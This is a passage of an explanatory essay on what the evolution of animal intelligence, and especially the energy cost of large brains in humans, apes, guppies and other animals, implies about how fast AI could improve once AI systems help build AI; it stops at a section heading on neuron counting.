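# What evolutionary limits on animal intelligence imply about the speed of AI takeoff

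## What could animal evolution tell us about the speed of AI progress?

The evolution of animal intelligence is the only known process that began without minds and produced minds able to build machines. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) use it as evidence, especially about how quickly AI could improve once AI systems do much of the work of improving AI. Animals have had nervous systems for more than half a billion years, and many of them learn, remember and solve problems, yet only one living species builds technology. Some writers conclude from this record that AI progress will be slow, others conclude that it will be sudden, and others argue that biology has no bearing on the question.

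### From the first neurons to the first farms

*Five Breakthroughs*, Bennett's (2021) model of how the human brain evolved, dates the first neurons to about 600 million years ago. Neurons may have evolved more than once. *Alternative neural systems* presents the case that comb jellies, a group of soft-bodied marine predators, evolved them independently of other animals, but in *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition*, Nejad Kourki (2025) considers the relation between the two kinds of neuron unclear.

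In Bennett's account, the earliest animals with a left and a right side could steer towards food and away from harm, and could change what they approached or avoided after a bad experience. Early vertebrates, which appeared more than 500 million years ago, added fuller trial-and-error learning, in which the animal predicts a reward and corrects the prediction. Bennett places planning, or playing out actions before taking them, in the first mammals, a little over 200 million years ago. Birds appeared about 150 million years ago, from a line that had split from the mammals' line more than 300 million years ago. Bennett cautions that placing an ability in a human ancestor doesn't rule it out in other lineages, because convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently evolve a similar trait, is common.

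Apes first appeared roughly 25 million years ago. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) dates the split between the human and chimpanzee lineages to 5.5–6.3 million years ago. *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis* puts the oldest fossil on the human side, *Sahelanthropus*, at 6–7 million years old. The two ranges only just overlap, which gives some idea of the error in both. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) dates the oldest known stone tools, from Lomekwi in Kenya, to 3.3 million years ago and the first hand-axes to about 1.75 million years ago. Hand-axes then stayed in use for more than a million years. The genus *Homo* appeared between those two dates, tentatively 2.8–2.5 million years ago according to *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity*.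 *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, and people began to domesticate plants and animals only 12,000–10,000 years ago.

On these figures, the human lineage has been separate from the chimpanzee lineage for about 1 per cent of the time since the first neurons appeared, and everything from farming to computers fits into the last 0.002 per cent. One can read the same dates as a long delay or a sudden arrival, depending on where one starts counting.

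### Takeoff, selection and fitness

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and its speed is disputed. People who expect a fast takeoff usually point to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which can then do the same work better. The idea goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same in turn. This "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

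Good described a feedback loop but not how fast it would run. Such a loop can accelerate, continue at a steady pace or die out, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the term "recursive self-improvement" broadly enough to cover all of these, including cases where people still do nearly all the work. The speed depends on the return on cognitive investment, which is how much extra ability comes from extra brain tissue, computing power or design effort. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) made this return the central question and used human evolution as one of the main sources of evidence.

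Mutation and the reshuffling of genes produce random heritable differences between individuals. Organisms produce more young than can survive, and natural selection is the process by which variants whose carriers leave more descendants become more common. Natural selection favours only fitness, which is an organism's expected contribution of offspring to later generations. Intelligence therefore spreads only to the extent that it raises fitness.

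Brain tissue also uses a lot of energy. The introduction to *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* describes the general assumption among biologists that relative brain size (brain size compared with what is expected for an animal of that body size) reflects a balance between the fitness gained from better cognition and the energy spent on the brain. Net selection on a trait depends on how much it increases fitness minus how much it reduces it. Suppose a mutation gives a bird a better memory for where it has hidden food, which increases its surviving young by 3%, but the extra brain tissue reduces them by 2%. The mutation will spread, but only at the pace of a 1% advantage. If a run of poor winters raises the reduction to 4%, the mutation will tend to disappear, even though the birds that carry it are still smarter. Brain size can therefore grow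 slowly or even shrink when intelligence has large benefits, and fast growth may mean only that the extra tissue has become less harmful to fitness.

### Comparing a crow, a person and a language model

All of this assumes that "intelligence" names one thing that animals and machines have in different amounts. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) refers to a collection of more than 70 definitions. Reproductive success can't substitute for any of them because, as Hutter points out, bacteria survive and replicate very well but are not very intelligent. Some biologists also speak of cognition in slime moulds and plants, and Nejad Kourki discusses the concern that if every kind of responsiveness counts as cognition, the term no longer distinguishes cognition from other life processes.

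The most ambitious attempt at a universal scale is one that Hutter developed with the computer scientist Shane Legg. It defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and gives each agent π a score between zero and one:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected reward in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates that environment, so simpler environments carry more weight. In principle, a crow, a person and a language model (an AI system trained on large amounts of text) all have a score on this scale, but nobody can work out those scores because no general procedure can compute K. The weights are also a choice, based on mathematical simplicity rather than on the forests, rivals and hidden food that a crow's fitness depended on.

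Researchers can compare animals and AI systems on particular tasks, but the ranking depends on the task. A language model can write working software, but it has no body with which to fly through a wood and find food stored weeks earlier, as a crow can. Rohin Shah and Buck Shlegeris, two AI safety researchers, once suggested that "dog-level AI" should mean a neural network that would do about as well as a dog if it replaced the brain in a dog's body. They noted that such a system might be superhuman at many tasks that dogs never have to do. "Human-level" is similarly imprecise. In this debate, it usually means that AI can do a particular set of tasks, the work of human researchers.

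The choice of scale affects whether growth looks explosive. Hutter gives the example of a chess program whose playing strength, I, rises steadily until it reaches 1, which represents perfect play. Measured by 1/(1 − I), the same program passes 10 when I is 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999, and approaches infinity in finite time. Hutter thinks I is the more sensible scale for chess, but there is no agreed scale for animal intelligence, and the claim that intelligence "shot up" in the human lineage depends on one.

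For this reason some forecasters define takeoff by its effects. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed calling it slow if world economic output completes a doubling within four years before it first doubles within one year. Others call a takeoff slow if it lasts years and fast if it lasts months. Still others ask whether progress breaks with the earlier trend, however long takeoff lasts. Because these definitions differ, two people can agree about what will happen and still disagree about whether takeoff will be fast.

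### Four conclusions from one record

The whole debate is loose in this way. Most of it took place in blog posts, interviews and comment threads, where people rarely stated their premises in full. Participants have also compared AI with evolution in different respects. Some rank animals by their number of neurons and ask how much ability each tenfold increase added. Ajeya Cotra, in a 2020 draft report on when transformative AI might arrive, estimated that all nervous systems over evolutionary history performed about 10^41 arithmetic operations. She used this as one of six reference points for how much computation it would take to build such a system. Her estimate doesn't directly bear on how fast ability rises near the end of that process. The arguments that do bear on takeoff can be reduced to four.

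The slow evolution of animal intelligence implies a slow AI takeoff only if three conditions hold. First, natural selection must have favoured greater intelligence through much of the 600 million years of animal evolution. If a more intelligent fish would have left no more descendants than its neighbours, the delay doesn't show that intelligence is hard to produce. Second, the delay must have come from a shortage of better designs within evolution's reach. Third, AI developers must face the same shortage, with no shortcut around it. They may have a shortcut, because they can study brains that have already evolved.

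*High intelligence is rare in animals, so it must either seldom bring a net benefit or be hard to evolve.* How rare it is depends on the definition. Only humans qualify if the test is technology, but several distantly related lineages qualify if it is flexible problem-solving. The human case is also weak evidence about how likely intelligence was to evolve, because only worlds where it evolved contain anyone to ask the question (an observer-selection effect). If intelligence is hard to evolve, engineers may find it hard to build too. A lack of net benefit to animals would not imply this, because AI developers have their own reasons for wanting intelligence.

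Those who expect a sudden takeoff start from the apes. They argue that humans appeared quickly once apes existed, so AI could go from modest to overwhelming ability in a short time. Yudkowsky argues that if each further gain in ability required exponentially more selection, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and it did not. He calls this summary "incredibly oversimplified" and defends a longer one. The inference rests on three assumptions. The first is that the rapid change was in brains. Key, however, describes tools and bodies that altered each other over millions of years, and much of what people can do depends on cumulative culture, the knowledge that each generation inherits and adds to. The second is that selection did not simply begin to favour intelligence at a late date, which is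 roughly Christiano's objection. The third is that AI has a comparable period of steep returns ahead of it.

Some biological limits on animal brains don't apply to AI, since a computer doesn't have to fit through a birth canal or live on foraged food. But animal evolution is irrelevant to AI only if such limits fully explain why high intelligence evolved so late and so rarely. If part of the reason is that good designs are scarce, that part may apply to any search for intelligence, including AI research. If biological limits do explain everything, animal evolution isn't evidence for either a fast or a slow takeoff.

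### Difficulty, payoff and speed

The fossil record shows only the combined result of three things: how hard better minds are to find, how much they benefit the animals that have them, and how fast the process that improves them can run. Inferences from animal evolution to the speed of AI progress go wrong most easily when people mistake evidence about one of these for evidence about another.

Difficulty is a property of the space of possible designs. It is how many variations one must try, or how much thinking one must do, before finding a better design. Yudkowsky describes a pessimistic view on which an amount of work *w* produces an improvement proportional only to log(*w*), so each equal step takes a multiple of the work of the last and self-improvement soon stalls. Brain fossils do not measure this difficulty directly. Yudkowsky acknowledges this limit in his own favoured evidence in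 *New report*, the post that announced his paper. The growth of hominid brains shows that additional brain brought rising returns in fitness, presumably because its wiring had improved, but it leaves open how intelligence itself grows with brain size.

The payoff from intelligence depends on the animal and how it lives. Biologists have begun to measure this payoff within species by giving animals a cognitive test and then tracking how long they survive or how many young they raise. *How does cognition determine an individual's fitness?* (Madden, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 45 such studies on 26 species, which reported 211 relationships between test performance and some measure of fitness. Of these, 149 (71 per cent) showed no statistically significant link. Animals that performed better on the test had higher fitness in 48 and lower fitness in 14. Larger studies were less likely to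 report a link, which suggests that the published results overstate how common such links are.

That is weak support for the idea that cleverness is generally an advantage, though it isn't strong evidence against it either. None of the studies measured lifetime reproduction; the closest counted the young that reached independence in a single year. If a trait has already spread through a whole species, there are also no differences left to correlate with anything. And wild birds of one species vary too little to show what a far more intelligent bird would gain. Still, the result makes it unsafe to assume that evolution was pushing steadily towards intelligence for 600 million years and failing. How much an AI company gains from a more capable system is a separate question, since it depends on what customers and researchers can do with that system.

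The speed of progress depends on how many rounds of improvement fit into a year. The length of a round is called the generation time, which is the time from parent to offspring in animals and from one system to its successor in AI. At 25 years per generation, about 240,000 generations have passed in the six million years since the split from chimpanzees. The same number of rounds would take 120,000 years if developers produced a new AI system every six months, and less than six months if a round took one minute. Neither figure is a forecast, since engineers can change far more of a design in one round than mutation does. They show only that a problem of fixed difficulty could take almost any length of time to solve. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls generation time a neglected parameter in work on AI, and shows that as long as it stays above some fixed minimum, ability cannot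 reach infinity in finite time, however large the gain from each round.

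## What does a larger brain cost an animal?

The main drawback of a larger brain is the energy it uses. An adult human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, according to *The Expensive-Tissue Hypothesis in Vertebrates*, a review of research on brains and guts. An animal can't also use that energy to grow, escape or produce young, which is one reason high intelligence could be rare even if better brains are easy for evolution to find.

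### Why brain tissue uses so much energy

Neurons signal by letting ions (electrically charged atoms) flow through their outer membranes. A neuron has to pump the ions back before it can signal again, and some pumping continues even when it isn't signaling, because ions leak. Pumping accounts for most of the brain's high energy use. Neurons also use energy to make neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals from one cell to the next.

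According to Aiello's *Brains and guts in human evolution*, the human brain uses 11.2 watts per kilogram, more than 22 times as much as resting muscle. A 65-kilogram man's brain weighs 1.3 kilograms and uses 14.6 watts, or roughly 300 kilocalories (kcal) a day. The brain of an average mammal of his weight would use 3 watts.

By Aiello's figures, the brain accounts for 16 per cent of a man's basal metabolic rate, the energy a resting body uses per unit of time. Isler and van Schaik give 20–25 per cent in *How Humans Evolved Large Brains*. Both estimates are well above the roughly 9 per cent that Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012) cite for other primates in *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*.

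An animal can't save much of this energy by thinking less. Isler and van Schaik note that the brain's energy use changes little between activities, and that an energy shortage may damage it permanently. An animal therefore has to be able to feed its brain even in the worst week of the year. Brain scans published in 2023 show that the regions that expanded most in human evolution use more energy per gram than the rest of the brain, so an estimate of the human brain's energy use may be slightly too low if it treats the brain as an enlarged ape brain.

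### A smaller gut for a larger brain

The human brain is about a kilogram heavier than the brain of an average mammal of human size, yet the human basal metabolic rate is about what you would expect for a mammal that size. If the brain uses more energy and the total is unchanged, some other part of the body must use less. To explain this, Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed the expensive-tissue hypothesis in 1995, which holds that human ancestors offset the energy used by larger brains by evolving smaller guts.

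Aiello and Wheeler compared the five organs that use the most energy for their weight: the brain, heart, kidneys, liver and gut. They make up just under 7 per cent of a human body's weight and account for just under 70 per cent of its basal metabolic rate. Using measurements of other primates, Aiello and Wheeler calculated how much each organ would weigh in a typical 65-kilogram primate. The expected total was 4.45 kilograms, close to the human total of 4.40. The human heart and kidneys were about as heavy as expected, but the brain was 850 grams heavier and the gut was 781 grams lighter, about 60 per cent of its expected weight.

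Gut tissue uses 12.2 watts per kilogram, so having 0.781 kilograms less of it saves about 9.5 watts. The extra 0.85 kilograms of brain tissue, at 11.2 watts per kilogram, also uses about 9.5 watts.

A match this close in a single species could be a coincidence, but Aiello gives a reason to expect the energy saving to come from the gut. The heart has to be large enough to pump blood round the body, and the kidneys large enough to concentrate urine. The liver stores the glucose the brain depends on, so it can't shrink as the brain grows. Muscle uses so little energy at rest that, to save the same amount of energy, a human would have to replace 19 kilograms of it, 70 per cent of the total, with tissue that used none. The size of the gut is more flexible because it depends on diet. Leaves need long fermentation in a large gut, whereas ripe fruit, oily seeds and meat don't.

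On this account, a larger brain therefore required a better diet, but the diet needn't have been what made a larger brain useful. Aiello calls diet a "prime releaser" to distinguish it from a "prime mover" such as the demands of living in larger groups. If she is right, larger brains may have been useful, and evolution may have been able to produce them, long before better food supplied enough energy to sustain them.

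The fossils fit this sequence loosely. Australopithecines, the small-brained relatives of early humans, had braincases averaging 469 cubic centimetres, which did not grow significantly over a long period. Shortly after two million years ago, *Homo ergaster* (an early form of *Homo erectus*) had a braincase of just over 800 cubic centimetres. A skeleton from Nariokotome in Kenya also has a barrel-shaped chest and a narrower abdomen than an australopithecine. Guts don't fossilise, so researchers infer the smaller gut from the shape of the ribs and pelvis.

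### Looking for the same trade-off in other animals

If brains and guts generally trade off, large-brained species should tend to have small guts. Aiello and Wheeler found this pattern in 18 species of monkeys and apes, with a correlation of −0.69 between relative brain size and relative gut size. Red howler monkeys have large guts and small brains for their size, while tufted capuchins have small guts and large brains.

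The pattern did not hold up in a larger sample. Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler (2011), in *Energetics and the evolution of human brain size*, compared the brains and organs of 100 mammal species, including 23 primates. They adjusted for fat-free body mass, because a fat animal's organs look small relative to its total weight even when they are a normal size. In species with larger brains, neither the gut nor any other organ that uses a lot of energy was smaller.

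But they did have less fat. Navarrete and colleagues see fat and brains as alternative protections against starvation: an animal can carry reserves through a lean season or be clever enough to find food in it. Fat uses little energy itself, but carrying it takes energy, especially for an animal that climbs or has to flee. Humans have both large brains and plenty of fat, which may be possible because walking on two legs reduces the energy needed to carry the extra weight.

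Jack Baker, a researcher not involved in the work, says in Live Science's *Costs of 'Expensive' Human Brain Still Up For Debate* that the link with fat did not appear among primates, and that the original hypothesis was specifically about human origins. Isler and van Schaik, who both worked on the mammal study, partly agree. They reject the trade-off as a general rule but think it might still explain the difference between humans and great apes. Settling this would take detailed measurements of great apes' bodies.

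Results from other groups of animals are mixed. Studies of bats and birds found no trade-off between brain and gut, although flying animals digest food so quickly that their guts may not be able to shrink much further. Across 194 bird species, those with larger brains had smaller breast muscles, which power flight. Tsuboi, Husby and colleagues (2014), in *Comparative support for the expensive tissue hypothesis*, found that larger-brained species of cichlid fish in Lake Tanganyika had smaller guts and provided more parental care. *Peromyscus* and *Otomys*, two groups of rodents that colonized mountains independently, have smaller brains at high altitude than their lowland relatives. *Counter-gradient variation and the expensive tissue hypothesis explain parallel brain size reductions* attributes this to the difficulty of supplying a large brain with fuel and oxygen. *Testing the expensive-tissue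 hypothesis' prediction of inter-tissue competition using causal modelling* describes other tests for trade-offs between the brain and the liver, muscles and testes.

Later work has weakened the puzzle that the hypothesis was meant to explain. Aiello wrote that mammals with relatively large brains do not have relatively high basal metabolic rates. Isler and van Schaik later found that they do, once the analysis accounts for body mass and how closely the species are related. Among primates, differences in basal metabolic rate can account for up to 35 per cent of the variation in relative brain size. Many large-brained animals use more energy overall, so they don't need to offset all of the brain's energy use with savings elsewhere.

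### Guppies bred for larger brains

Comparisons between species can show that two traits occur together, but not whether one causes the other. Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues therefore ran an experiment on guppies, small fish that breed quickly. They started with three separate stocks descended from guppies in a Trinidad river, each with 75 breeding pairs. From each stock, they bred one line for larger brains relative to body length and one for smaller.

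*Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* reports that guppy lines bred for large and small brains differed by 9 per cent in relative brain size after two generations. By the fifth generation the difference was 15.4 per cent, and the lines also differed by 11.9 per cent in their number of neurons. Because the researchers bred the lines in opposite directions, the large-brained line's gain over an ordinary guppy was smaller than these differences.

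The large-brained fish had smaller guts and fewer young. *Being Smart Comes at a Price*, a summary of the experiment, adds that the young were no smaller than those of the other lines. The large-brained fish did not seem to make up for the smaller gut, since Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2015), in *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency*, found that they were no keener to eat than small-brained fish and no better at digesting their food. Large-brained females also grew more slowly in their first ten weeks.

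The evidence for a benefit is weaker. Large-brained females did better than small-brained ones in a learning task, but two other biologists, Healy and Rowe, questioned whether this showed that larger brains improve learning. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues defended their interpretation in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (2013). *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning* reports a later experiment, in which 96 females from the seventh generation had to learn which choice brought food and relearn it each time the experimenters switched the reward. Brain size did not predict how the fish went about learning.

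The guppies evolved larger brains within a few generations of selective breeding, which indicates that wild guppies already carried the genetic variants needed. If larger brains had been a clear advantage in the river, natural selection should already have made those variants common. The most likely reason it had not is that the disadvantages of larger brains roughly offset their benefits. This applies only to modest increases in brain size, since the experimenters did not breed a new kind of guppy brain.

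In National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, Aiello said she was "a bit concerned with extending the conclusion beyond guppies", and hoped for similar work on mammals such as mice. Goncerzewicz, Górkiewicz and colleagues (2022), in *Brain size, gut size and cognitive abilities*, have since studied mice from lines bred for a high or low metabolic rate. Mice with a high basal metabolic rate had larger guts than the others and brains of ordinary size, yet they did better in cognitive tests, which is the opposite of what the simple trade-off would suggest.

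Learning itself can reduce fitness, apart from the resources needed to grow a brain. Isler and van Schaik cite experiments in which fruit flies were less fertile after going through learning trials. The larvae of flies bred for learning ability also coped less well with harsh conditions, and flies bred to survive harsh conditions were worse at learning. Fruit flies have tiny brains, so cognition can evidently reduce fitness even in animals without large brains.

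### Any saving will do

Isler and van Schaik had already proposed a broader account, the expensive brain hypothesis, in *The Expensive Brain* (2009). They argued that a larger brain requires a species to take in more energy or use less of it on other functions, including digestion, movement, growth and reproduction. A species may do several of these at once. The gut is then only one of many places where energy use could fall, which would explain why tests of a single organ give such different results in cichlids, bats and mammals as a whole.

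Slower reproduction is an especially large drawback of a bigger brain. Among mammals that bear a single well-developed infant, larger-brained species take longer to mature. Among those that bear litters of helpless young, larger-brained species have smaller litters instead. In both groups, larger-brained species have fewer young per year, so their populations also recover more slowly from losses. Some carnivores with relatively large brains can still raise more offspring in less time because other members of the group help feed the young.

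The hypothesis is so broad that it is hard to refute. When one organ shows no trade-off, a defender can always point to another function or to higher energy intake. But it does predict that several measures of energy supply and survival together should explain brain size better than any one of them. Isler and van Schaik tested this on nonhuman primates. Maximum lifespan and diet quality explained about 43 per cent of the variation in relative brain size. Replacing diet quality with a measure of how steady the diet is through the year raised this to 51.5 per cent, and adding newborn weight raised it to 79 per cent. Adding group size and help with infants raised it only to 82.5 per cent.

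Isler and van Schaik infer from this that the benefits of cleverness are widespread among primates, but that species differ in their ability to sustain a large brain. The figures alone can't establish this, because a long lifespan may allow a large brain to evolve, or a large brain may help an animal live longer. A good diet could likewise be a cause or a result of a large brain. They acknowledge that after millions of years in which these traits have influenced each other, a correlation no longer reveals which came first. The weak effect of group size does count against the idea that social life alone determines which primates evolve large brains.

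### Seasons and a steady supply

If a brain needs a constant supply of energy, seasons of scarcity should favour smaller brains. But a larger brain might also help an animal find other food when its usual food runs out, which biologists call the cognitive buffer hypothesis. Isler and van Schaik found both effects in monkeys and apes. Species with large brains had steadier diets than the seasons in their habitats would predict, so their brains apparently helped them. Yet primates whose diets still varied a lot over the year had smaller brains. Frogs and marsupials in more seasonal places also tend to have smaller brains, while some birds in such places tend to have larger ones.

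Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke (2025), in *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments*, tested the two ideas against each other in a computer simulation. Each simulated animal moved around a 20-by-20 grid, eating food of some colours and avoiding poison of others. In the simplest version the colours stayed the same throughout an episode of 100 steps, and in the hardest they changed through four seasons. Each animal was controlled by a small artificial neural network that learned during the animal's lifetime. The researchers bred from the best 15 of 150 animals for 400 generations, with mutations that could add or remove network connections, and repeated the process 20 times for each condition.

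When network size did not affect energy use, networks grew about equally in every environment. Heesom-Green and colleagues then made energy use rise in proportion to network size. Networks now evolved to be smaller in every environment, and they were smaller in the four-season world than in worlds with one or two seasons. The animals in more seasonal worlds found less food, and a statistical analysis linked their smaller networks to this lower intake. This supports the expensive brain hypothesis over the cognitive buffer hypothesis, at least in this simulated world.

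However, the networks that evolved under the energy penalty gathered about as much food as the larger ones. Much of the extra size had brought little benefit, so even a small penalty could be expected to remove it. The simulation does not show what would happen if a larger network could find food that a smaller one could not. The networks also had no memory beyond the changes that learning made to their connections, which limited how much an animal could gain from tracking the seasons. Heesom-Green and colleagues call their environments highly simplified and advise caution in generalising from them.

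### Birth and childhood

A human baby's head barely fits through its mother's pelvis, and many anthropologists have seen this as a further limit on brain size. In the traditional account, known as the obstetrical dilemma, walking upright requires a narrow pelvis while a large brain requires a wide one. On this view, human babies are helpless because they have to be born before their heads grow too large.

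Critics doubt that slightly wider hips would make walking much less efficient. Some propose that pregnancy ends when the fetus needs more energy than its mother can supply, which would again make energy the limit. The dispute has limited bearing on adult intelligence because the birth canal restricts brain growth only before birth. A newborn human's brain is less than a third of its adult size, and the rest of its growth happens in childhood.

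Growing a human brain takes a lot of energy. *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development* combined brain scans from birth to adulthood to estimate how much glucose the brain uses at each age. At birth it uses the equivalent of 52.5 per cent of the body's resting energy in boys and 59.8 per cent in girls. The share peaks in childhood at about 66 per cent. The brain's energy needs may be one reason children grow slowly for several years. Other people have to feed them during that time, and so supply some of the energy their brains need.

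### How many hours a day can an ape eat?

Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel tried to turn the energy cost into a definite limit on the size of a primate's brain. Their model compares what an animal needs with what it can eat in a day:

Energy needed = 70 · M^0.75 + 6 · N

Energy eaten = H · 25.352 · M^0.526

Here M is body mass in kilograms, N is the number of neurons in billions and H is the number of hours spent feeding, with energy in kcal per day. The first term is a standard estimate of the energy a mammal's body needs at rest. The second assumes that every billion neurons use 6 kcal a day, a figure from earlier work. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* presents that work, which shows that the brain's energy use rises in proportion to its number of neurons, and concludes that energy limits the number of neurons rather than the size of the brain. Fonseca-Azevedo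 and Herculano-Houzel estimated hourly intake from the feeding times and body sizes of 11 primate species.

A gorilla of 124.7 kilograms with an estimated 33.4 billion neurons needs about 2,610 kcal a day for its body and about 200 for its brain. It can eat about 320 kcal an hour, so it has to feed for about 8.8 hours a day. Real gorillas average a little under eight hours and reach ten at most. For its brain to weigh 2 per cent of its body, as a human's does, the gorilla would need another 122 billion neurons, which would use another 733 kcal a day. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel estimate that this would take 2 hours 12 minutes more feeding, for a total of about 11 hours a day.

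Growing a larger body doesn't solve the problem, because food intake rises with roughly the square root of body mass while the body's energy needs rise faster. Beyond a certain size, a heavier ape has less energy left for its brain. A primate that fed for eight hours a day could support at most 53 billion neurons, and only if it weighed no more than 24 kilograms. On the same raw diet, *Homo erectus* would have had to feed for more than eight hours a day and modern humans for more than nine. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel conclude that *Homo erectus* probably overcame this limit by cooking, which makes more of the energy in food available.

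Cornélio, de Bittencourt-Navarrete and colleagues (2016), in *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking*, dispute both the limit and the proposed way around it. They object that the hourly intake formula comes from primates that eat mostly plants, and that early humans may have found far richer food. When they treat intake as independent of body mass, it has a much larger effect than body mass on the number of neurons an animal can sustain. In one of their examples, a gorilla that shrinks from 110 to 100 kilograms while eating the same amount each day saves enough energy to support 60 billion neurons instead of 33 billion.

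That example slightly understates the extra feeding time, because it assumes that the smaller gorilla would gather food just as fast. In the original equations, a smaller ape gathers food more slowly, but the same change still adds only about 26 minutes of feeding a day. A gorilla that already feeds for most of the day might not have 26 minutes to spare, but it wouldn't need a radical change in diet to free up that time.

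The dates also count against the cooking explanation. Cornélio and colleagues found no clear association between fire and human activity before about 790,000 years ago, when people at Gesher Benot Ya'aqov in Israel left hearths alongside stone tools. By then, brains had been growing for more than a million years. Old traces of fire survive badly, so earlier cooking remains possible, but the evidence doesn't require it. When the feeding-time model appeared, National Geographic pointed out that a shift to meat and fat could have supplied the extra energy without cooking.

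The amount of energy each neuron uses is uncertain too. At 6 kcal a day per billion neurons, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would use 516 kcal, about 70 per cent more than the 300 or so that Aiello's figures imply. With the lower estimate of energy use per neuron, the model would allow larger brains at every body size.

### A larger energy income

Newer measurements show that humans do use more energy than other apes. Researchers give a person or an ape water to drink that contains rare, heavier forms of hydrogen and oxygen. The hydrogen leaves the body only in water, but the oxygen also leaves in exhaled carbon dioxide. Researchers use the difference between the rates at which the two leave to calculate how much carbon dioxide the body has produced, and from that how much energy it has used.

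After allowing for body size and physical activity, humans use about 400 kcal a day more than chimpanzees and bonobos, 635 more than gorillas and 820 more than orangutans. Aiello (2025), in *The Homo erectus Female Revisited*, accepts that humans use the most energy for their size and that older estimates, which added up the energy used by a body's separate activities, were wrong.

This is consistent with the normal basal metabolic rate that she and Wheeler started with, because they compared humans with an average mammal. Apes are the more relevant comparison for human evolution. Humans also carry more fat than chimpanzees, which hides part of the difference because fat uses little energy and so lowers the human rate per kilogram. Isler and van Schaik compared the two species at the same fat-free body mass and estimated that a chimpanzee needs 1,080–1,250 kcal a day at rest, against 1,230–1,500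 for people in two hunter-gatherer populations. The chimpanzee figures come from only 27 animals, most of them infants, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

The extra 850 grams of brain in Aiello and Wheeler's comparison use about 200 kcal a day. Humans use 400 kcal a day more than chimpanzees, so a higher intake could have fueled all of the extra brain without a smaller gut. A smaller gut may still have helped, because humans also need energy to reproduce faster and live longer than other apes.

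The extra energy probably came from a different way of getting food. Aiello cites work on living hunter-gatherers which found that cooperative hunting and gathering yields more energy in less time than ape foraging. The researchers judged this more important than any saving from a smaller gut or more efficient walking. Large game is an unreliable source of food for one hunter, but sharing helps meet the brain's daily need for energy because people can eat on days when their own hunt fails.

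Sharing food also reduced the energy a mother needed to raise each child. Aiello estimates that a *Homo erectus* mother who gave birth as seldom as a chimpanzee, about every five and a half years, would have used 3.9 million kcal between births. With the human interval of about three years, the figure falls to 2.4 million. She could wean her children that early only if other people helped to feed them. Nobody knows whether sharing came before larger brains or developed alongside them. If cleverer people were also better at finding and sharing food, some of the extra food was a result of larger brains.

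Even a modest increase in food intake can support a much larger brain, because the brain depends on the energy left over after the body's needs are met. In Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel's model, a 60-kilogram ape that feeds for eight hours a day eats about 1,750 kcal. Its body needs about 1,510, which leaves enough for 40 billion neurons. If the ape finds 10 per cent more food per hour, the remainder rises by nearly three quarters and can support 69 billion neurons, more than the 62 billion the researchers predict for *Homo erectus*. The exact numbers depend on a disputed model, and an ape with enough energy for more neurons won't evolve them unless they also raise its fitness. But the energy limit on brain size rises with food intake, so a rapid increase in brain size may have needed only a slightly better way of getting food.

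## Do more neurons make an animal more intelligent?

Energy limits how many neurons an animal can support, but it doesn't determine how much ability those neurons add. How much they add matters because some forecasts of AI progress assume that larger artificial networks gain ability roughly as larger brains do.

### Four ways to measure a brain

The simplest measure is mass, and by mass humans come nowhere near the top. A human brain weighs about 1.5 kilograms, an African elephant's 4.6 and a sperm whale's almost 8. Biologists traditionally replied that a large body needs a large brain to run it, so they preferred relative brain size. The usual measure of it is the encephalization quotient (EQ):

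EQ = brain mass / (k · body mass^0.66)

Researchers choose the constant k so that an average mammal scores 1. Humans score around 7, and *Aging*, a review of elephant biology, gives living elephants about 2.

EQ ranks humans first but ranks some other animals wrongly. In the Slate Star Codex post *Neurons And Intelligence*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander points out that capuchin monkeys have a higher EQ than chimpanzees but are not as smart. Across primates, absolute brain size correlates with performance on cognitive tests much more closely than EQ does, according to *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*.

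Comparing animals by brain mass or EQ assumes that a gram of brain is equivalent in every animal. Mammal brains vary in size by a factor of about 100,000. *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of afrotherians* explains that researchers long assumed they were all scaled versions of one model. If they were, mass would be a good substitute for the number of neurons, but once researchers could count neurons quickly, they found that it was a poor one.

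Researchers can count all of an animal's neurons or only those in the pallium. The pallium is the upper part of the forebrain and includes the mammalian cortex and its counterpart in birds. Most neurons outside it are in the cerebellum, a densely packed structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement.

### Counting neurons by dissolving the brain

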